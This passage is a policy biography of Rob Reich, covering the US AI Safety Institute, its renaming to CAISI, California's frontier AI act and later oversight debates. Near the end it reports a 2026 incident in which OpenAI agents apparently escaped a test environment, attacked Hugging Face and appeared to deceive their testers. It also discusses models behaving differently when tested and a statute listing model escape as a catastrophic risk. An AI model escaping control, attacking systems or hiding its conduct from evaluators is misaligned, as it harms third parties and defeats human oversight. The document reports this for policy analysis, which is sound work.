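The institute published its strategic vision in May 2024. NIST listed its goals as advancing the science of AI safety, demonstrating and spreading good practice, and supporting institutions and communities working on the subject. Reich later divided the work slightly differently, into three parts: the science, building tests, and spreading safety practices and coordinating the people who worked on them in the US and abroad. Building tests was mainly Christiano's job and included the detailed agreements that gave the institute access to companies' models.

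In July the institute issued draft guidance for developers on preventing the deliberate misuse of their models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. Kelly told CSIS that the dangers included cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and fabricated images or recordings. She expected to start pre-release testing of models that year.

Reich said the coordinating work meant, in practice, helping to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Raimondo announced the network in Seoul in May, as TIME reported, and it first met in San Francisco on November 20 and 21. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

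Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined the model's general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and tendency to make things up. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, which supports Reich's case for common standards. Governments and philanthropies also committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content, including sexual images made without consent and material used for fraud.

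Reich's part in this is unclear. He claimed only to have helped with the launch. NIST's fact sheet doesn't name him, and the Commerce Department had assigned international work to Latonero. The fact sheet does say that civil society leaders attended, which fits his remit. The Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) describes an earlier meeting that also fits it, where outside experts gave the AI Safety Institute's leaders and staff their views on testing and risk assessment. But these meetings don't show what advice Reich gave, or whether the AI Safety Institute followed it.

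The tests also covered less ground than Harris had promised, focusing mostly on catastrophic risks. In 2025, Reich said they chiefly concerned national security, and mentioned biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and "autonomous replication," in which an AI system copies itself without human help. He no longer included bias. In November 2024, the institute began leading a task force on national security risks with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. The institute's wider work still addressed present harms, as the research on fraud and sexual images shows.

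### Whether to include China

At FAR.AI, someone asked Reich how Western safety institutes should deal with China. Speaking for himself, not the institute, he said governments could build an international network around democracy and human rights, which would leave China out, or around open science and the dangers every country wants to avoid, which would mean admitting any government that wished to join. Governments could also stay deliberately vague and decide later.

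Both designs carry risks. If Chinese developers work to different standards, a dangerous model could come from a laboratory that the network has no influence over, and it would spread beyond China. But a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may reveal something about how to make one, so governments have reason to be careful about whom they share it with.

Reich saw good arguments on both sides but leaned toward the scientific design. He thought democracies need some public bodies, such as the Federal Reserve, that partisan politics can't easily influence. He also wanted the institute to stand apart from geopolitical rivalry, though he did not go as far as saying that China should be a member. He wanted scientists to keep talking through unofficial channels when governments would not meet.

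The comparison with the Federal Reserve reflected a hope for the institute more than its actual status. The Federal Reserve was established by an act of Congress and funds itself. The institute had no authorizing law, and the administration that created it could not bind the next one.

The network's founders left out China, although it had attended the British summit (Silicon UK, *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*). Kelly had told CSIS in July that she wanted technical conversations among "trusted allies and partners." But NIST also invited scientists from governments outside the network to the San Francisco meeting.

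### A reaction mostly about someone else

The argument over the appointments began before they were official and was about Christiano. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited at least two anonymous sources who said NIST employees had threatened to resign. The employees reportedly feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also said officials had rushed his hiring.

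VentureBeat didn't say how many employees had made the threat. After the appointment, Ars Technica found no public statement from any NIST employee who was thinking of leaving, and the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing. Employees may well have been uneasy, but there is little evidence of a revolt.

Part of the worry was about method. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that NIST was entering "uncharted territory" by evaluating hypothetical risks, and that its scientists' apprehension was understandable. He also considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that the executive order required. The objection is weaker against that work than against forecasts of human extinction, because testers can already measure whether a model gives a novice useful help with a biological attack, even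 though such an attack may be hypothetical.

The press focused on Christiano's forecasts. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described him as predicting a "50/50" chance that AI would wipe out humanity. His podcast remarks, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024), were more qualified. He gave even odds that "doom" would come shortly after AI reached human level, and separately put the chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people at 10 to 20 percent.

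SiliconANGLE's report on the April announcement focused on Christiano, whom its headline called an "AI 'doomer'", and gave Reich one sentence. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* was neutral and gave Reich about as much space. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the post *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion* listed all five names but quoted only Christiano's biography, and one reader asked in reply how the Commerce Department had become so good at AI policy.

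Published reactions to Reich himself are hard to find. The Stanford Impact Labs interview was friendly, but the organization had helped make his leave possible. The scarcity of reactions shouldn't count as approval, because Reich was easy to overlook. He was an adviser with no power to make rules, and he arrived on the same day as one of the best-known people in AI safety.

People who feared effective altruism's influence could have objected to Reich's five years on GiveWell's board. The Department of Commerce left GiveWell out of his official biography, and neither SiliconANGLE nor FedScoop mentioned it. Effective altruists could have complained that the government had hired a man who accused MacAskill of hiding what longtermism demands.

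## What Reich has said and done since leaving, 2025 and 2026

Reich left the institute in January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to the White House, but he has not described his departure as a protest. That March, he told an audience at FAR.AI that the decision was difficult and that he had seriously considered staying. He was spending his sabbatical on government work, though most professors use theirs for their own projects. He had other things he wanted to finish before returning to Stanford full time in September, and he couldn't tell what the new administration would do with the institute.

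His listeners were mostly AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety groups have ties to effective altruism or Open Philanthropy. Reich jokingly guessed that Open Philanthropy funded FAR.AI too, and said that was a good bet wherever one went. He had been on GiveWell's board when GiveWell created Open Philanthropy.

### How extinction became a national security problem

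When someone asked Reich whether he worried about treating AI safety as a matter of national security, he said that around 2014 to 2016 the people who worried about AI were chiefly effective altruists and researchers funded by Open Philanthropy. They talked about existential risk and about thought experiments in which a machine told to make paperclips wipes out humanity. He thought this was, on the most charitable description, "not especially politically savvy" as a way of reaching governments.

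Then people started to say "catastrophic risk" instead. Someone, perhaps a group connected with CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates AI's dangers, built a demonstration of a model helping with a biological weapon. Officials who knew little about AI could see at once why that mattered. Governments already had laws, budgets and experts for biological weapons, but none for paperclip machines. "And it worked," Reich said, and later efforts followed the same path. By early 2025, he thought, the favored phrase had changed again, to "transformational AI," which could also cover worries about jobs.

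He described this strategy without endorsing it, and he couldn't name anyone who had carried it out. His dates are also imprecise. Language models in 2016 couldn't give useful advice about pathogens, so the demonstrations must have come years after the period he was describing. His account is best read as an informed observer's impression of how a movement learned to talk to policymakers in Washington.

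The word he used, "rebrand," also covers two different things. Some people may have kept worrying about extinction and picked a phrase that officials would tolerate. Others may have concluded that biological weapons were the more urgent problem, or at least the one they could test for, in which case the new phrase was more accurate. An attack that kills 100,000 people is a catastrophe whether or not it threatens the species, and a government can reasonably prepare for it without holding any view about the far future.

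In their review of *What We Owe the Future*, Reich and Manuali had accused MacAskill of presenting a mild version of longtermism as branding. Reich now described a similar rebranding with more amusement than indignation. He had just spent nine months at an agency that, by his own account, mainly tested for national security risks, so his job was partly a result of the rebranding.

He told the audience that he had a "love-hate relationship" with effective altruists, some of whom he counted as friends. He said they talk a great deal about epistemic humility, an awareness of how much one might be wrong about, but in his experience seldom practice it. He described a "lamentable excess of confidence or hubris" in how they communicate. His criticism has little to do with whether AI is dangerous, but it matters to officials, who can't check most forecasts about AI themselves and have to judge the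 forecaster.

### Drafting the law before the disaster

A questioner who expected rapid change within five years called the government radically unprepared. Reich replied that society was unprepared too. He said democracy should lag behind new technology, because legislators who act early are regulating something that hasn't matured or spread. This is a more relaxed view than the one in *System Error*, which complained that companies move too fast for legislators to act in time.

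He described two simplified models of how policy changes. In the first, governments take small steps over many years. He gave Europe's data protection law, its AI Act and the American and British safety institutes as examples, and thought the world might be in the second or third year of a decade in which such steps were possible. In the second, politicians have to be seen to respond to a disaster, as they did with the Patriot Act after September 11, 2001. "It's perverse to wish for a catastrophe, but nevertheless, we await one," he said.

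Based on the second model, he advised people who care about AI safety to have dramatic laws and regulatory structures ready to use after each of several kinds of catastrophe. He thought far fewer people were doing this than were working on gradual reform.

The Patriot Act shows why having drafts ready before a crisis could work and why it is risky. Congress passed it about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and it included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. Whoever has a draft ready gets a large say in what becomes law when legislators have the least time to read it. If a few donor-funded groups write the drafts, their donors could gain the kind of unaccountable influence that Reich criticized in *Just Giving*. Publishing the drafts early and inviting opponents to criticize them would help.

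His other example, the response to the Tuskegee study, is more encouraging. For 40 years the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama. The press exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress passed a law on research with human subjects, which led to a lasting system of ethics review. Reich had recommended similar review for AI in 2022. His strategy suits catastrophes that a society survives, so it doesn't help with extinction.

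### Reputation at NeurIPS

When asked where independent people could do the most good, Reich discussed the norms of AI researchers. He said that a search of abstracts from the 2023 and 2024 meetings of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, would find "safety" or "security" in less than 10 percent of papers and posters. He called this a terrible allocation of human talent. Elsewhere in the talk, he again compared the field's norms unfavorably with those of gene-editing researchers.

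The figure is plausible but rough. NeurIPS accepted about 4,000 papers in 2024, so even 9 percent would be about 360. A search for two words misses papers on interpretability or robustness whose abstracts use neither word, and it picks up papers on, say, the safety of warehouse robots. The count also can't establish what the right share would be, since a tenth of researchers would be enough if they could solve the problem. His argument depends on a judgment that safety work is falling behind, which the count only illustrates.

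Funders such as Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy offer prizes and grants for safety research, and Reich approved. But he thought researchers care most about their standing with one another, which they earn largely through conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. He suggested that his listeners run for the boards of these conferences, and he didn't want the Commerce Department telling the conferences what to do.

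There is a precedent for this that involved no legislature. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and thousands of researchers had to write something about it to get their papers accepted. But a conference can influence only the work submitted to it, so a company that keeps its most capable model secret doesn't need a reviewer's approval.

### What became of the institute

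In March 2025 Reich was cautiously hopeful about the AI Safety Institute. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, and a few others had left, but he believed most of the staff remained. His main fear was that the administration, which was dismissing recently hired employees across the government, might gut the institute without meaning to.

He thought the institute's narrow focus would protect it, because a Republican administration had as much reason as a Democratic one to worry about biological weapons and automated cyberattacks. Britain had just renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and as far as he could tell only the branding had changed. He also expected companies to keep submitting models for testing, because outside testing served their interests as much as it had in 2023.

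Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and presented the change as a turn toward innovation and away from regulation. The center kept the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its new tasks included assessing rival countries' AI systems and resisting foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies.

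So Reich was right that the national security testing would survive, and for roughly the reason he gave, but he was less right about the rest. He had wanted the institute to stand apart from geopolitical rivalry, and its successor has to take America's side. Lutnick's plan also had little room for the civil society work Reich had been assigned. The rebranding that Reich described at FAR.AI may have saved the tests while leaving everything outside national security easy to drop.

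By the following summer some people were discussing mandatory tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a commentary on a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The commentary therefore concludes that the requirement would work only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If five companies finished models in the same month and the center could test only two, the other three could be released untested without anyone breaking a rule, and Reich's old team would have had the same problem.

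### Back at Stanford

According to his curriculum vitae, Reich stopped co-directing Stanford's philanthropy center in 2025 and became an associate director of HAI again in 2026. In 2025 he also started a course on AI governance, which he teaches with Sanmi Koyejo, Anka Reuel and Nathaniel Persily. It combines philosophy, geopolitics, law and technical methods, and students can take it through departments including computer science, law and philosophy. The course is one attempt to address a problem he had described at FAR.AI, where he complained of a "conveyor belt" that carried computer science students from their first semester to a start-up or a big technology company with little thought about policy.

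Reich has kept writing about nonprofits, including their work with AI companies. "Beyond Pilots and PR," a paper with Vera Lummis and Angela Aristidou listed on his HAI profile, examines partnerships between nonprofits and frontier AI labs and recommends ways to structure them. It is dated October 7, probably in 2026. These partnerships raise a concern familiar to Reich, that a charity that builds its services around a donated model may find it hard to leave if the company changes the terms.

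Reich is interested in AI companies' legal forms for similar reasons. He discussed them on the podcast Pretrained, probably in 2026, since he is introduced in the episode as both a former institute adviser and HAI's associate director. The show's description mentions the "corporate-form gymnastics" behind OpenAI's restructuring, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit arm in 2019 and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation in 2025, which a nonprofit foundation still formally controls.

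Directors of such a corporation must weigh a stated public benefit against profit, but generally only shareholders can sue them for neglecting it, so the public can't enforce that duty. Reich had seen a smaller corporate restructuring from the inside when GiveWell spun out Open Philanthropy. On the podcast he also criticized Silicon Valley's talk of "democratizing" AI, a word that can mean giving people access to a product without any say over it.

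### California's definition of catastrophe

Much of Reich's recent policy work has been for California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on September 29, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The law requires developers to disclose how they handle severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and allows the state's attorney general to seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply.

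The Act gives "catastrophic risk" a precise meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
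- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Analysts at the California State Assembly summarized the threshold as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, leaving out injuries. Either version is far below extinction. The last item on the list, a model escaping control, comes straight from the older worry about existential risk, but legislators tied it to a number of casualties that a court could count.

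Reich and Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at Berkeley's School of Information, wrote recommendations on carrying out the Act for workshops held by the state's Department of Technology. The paper is dated September 25 with no year, but it must be from 2026, because Newsom hadn't yet signed the Act on that day in 2025.

The department has the narrow task of advising the legislature on whether to update the definitions of the models and companies the Act covers. It must do this by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The Act currently defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The department must favor definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify,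 and that let a company know in advance whether the law will apply to it.

A computing threshold does well on all of these counts, but computing is only an indirect measure of danger. If engineers learn to get the same abilities from a fifth of the computing, a model that needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations now needs 4 × 10²⁵, and it falls outside the law without being any safer. A threshold based on what a model can do would still cover that model, but the company wouldn't know whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model. Such a threshold would also require a reliable test, and Reich had joined the federal institute to promote the science of testing models.

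The Act has a related weakness. The Assembly's analysts noted that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Reich had objected to companies making up their own procedures and calling them red teaming, which the Act still allows if they publish a description.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reich discussed the incident at a Stanford panel with the physicist Surya Ganguli and the computer scientist Diyi Yang. Yang was struck by how many agents had worked together, and for how long. According to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, Reich was more worried by what looked like deliberate deception, which he had read about in reports by METR and Redwood Research,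 two organizations that study AI risks. He said that nobody has a mature science for explaining how frontier models behave, and so "I think we have genuine cause for concern."

This was a worry about AI systems acting against their developers, which he had hardly mentioned in his interviews of 2022 and 2024. Deception also complicates his trust in testing, because a test predicts a model's later behavior only if the model acts roughly the same way when nobody is testing it. If agents hide what they are doing when they expect humans to look, a clean result is weaker evidence of how they will behave later. "Looked like" is a sensible hedge, though. Yang pointed out that models are known to exploit shortcuts to meet an objective, and concealment might be another learned shortcut.

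The attack also exposed a gap in the federal testing Reich had helped to run. The institute tested models before companies released them, but these agents did their damage during a company's own testing. California's Act partly covers this earlier stage. *SB 53*, the bill that became the Act, requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

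Newsom responded in September with an executive order on independent oversight and named four outside experts to advise on it. They were Reich; Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment at Johns Hopkins; and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The four are considering whether to require independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies and an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", for frontier models, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

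The verifiers fit Reich's long-standing views better than the switch does. In his statement for the governor's announcement, he mentioned testing, evaluation and independent assessment but not a shutoff. Pinney (2026), in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group*, reports that Reich considered even an escape-proof testing environment a "band-aid." He preferred to speed up the science of measuring AI and give policymakers better tools for understanding it.

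He also told Pinney that serious dangers from AI were "no longer in the realm of the hypothetical," and that security is among the oldest purposes of government. The incident falls between his two models of policy change. There is no sign that it caused harm on the scale the Act defines as a catastrophe, but it was alarming enough to prompt an executive order within two months. Reich spoke of a policy window opening.

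He called states "laboratories of democracy," where governments can try out different policies. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, even as New York, Illinois and other states have taken up bills that, like California's, center on published safety frameworks. On November 18 Newsom released a wide-ranging set of recommendations, which LAist covered in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). It is unclear how many of the recommendations came from Reich.

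### Whether to slow down

On November 9 Reich interviewed Jacob Coxon before about 200 people at Stanford. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were raising the risk of human extinction by rushing to build AI that improves itself. Coxon wanted governments to limit training to 5 percent of the computing used for AI, with an international agency to monitor the chips (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*).

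Reich mostly asked questions, including whether the world was on the brink of an intelligence explosion. Coxon called political activism "kind of cringe" and said it was a shame that anyone had to resort to it. Reich asked whether he would prefer "a benevolent technocrat in charge to solve all the problems," and Coxon said that ideally he would. Reich had asked effective altruists nearly the same question in 2015. Reich does not appear to have said publicly whether he would support Coxon's limit or any other slowdown.
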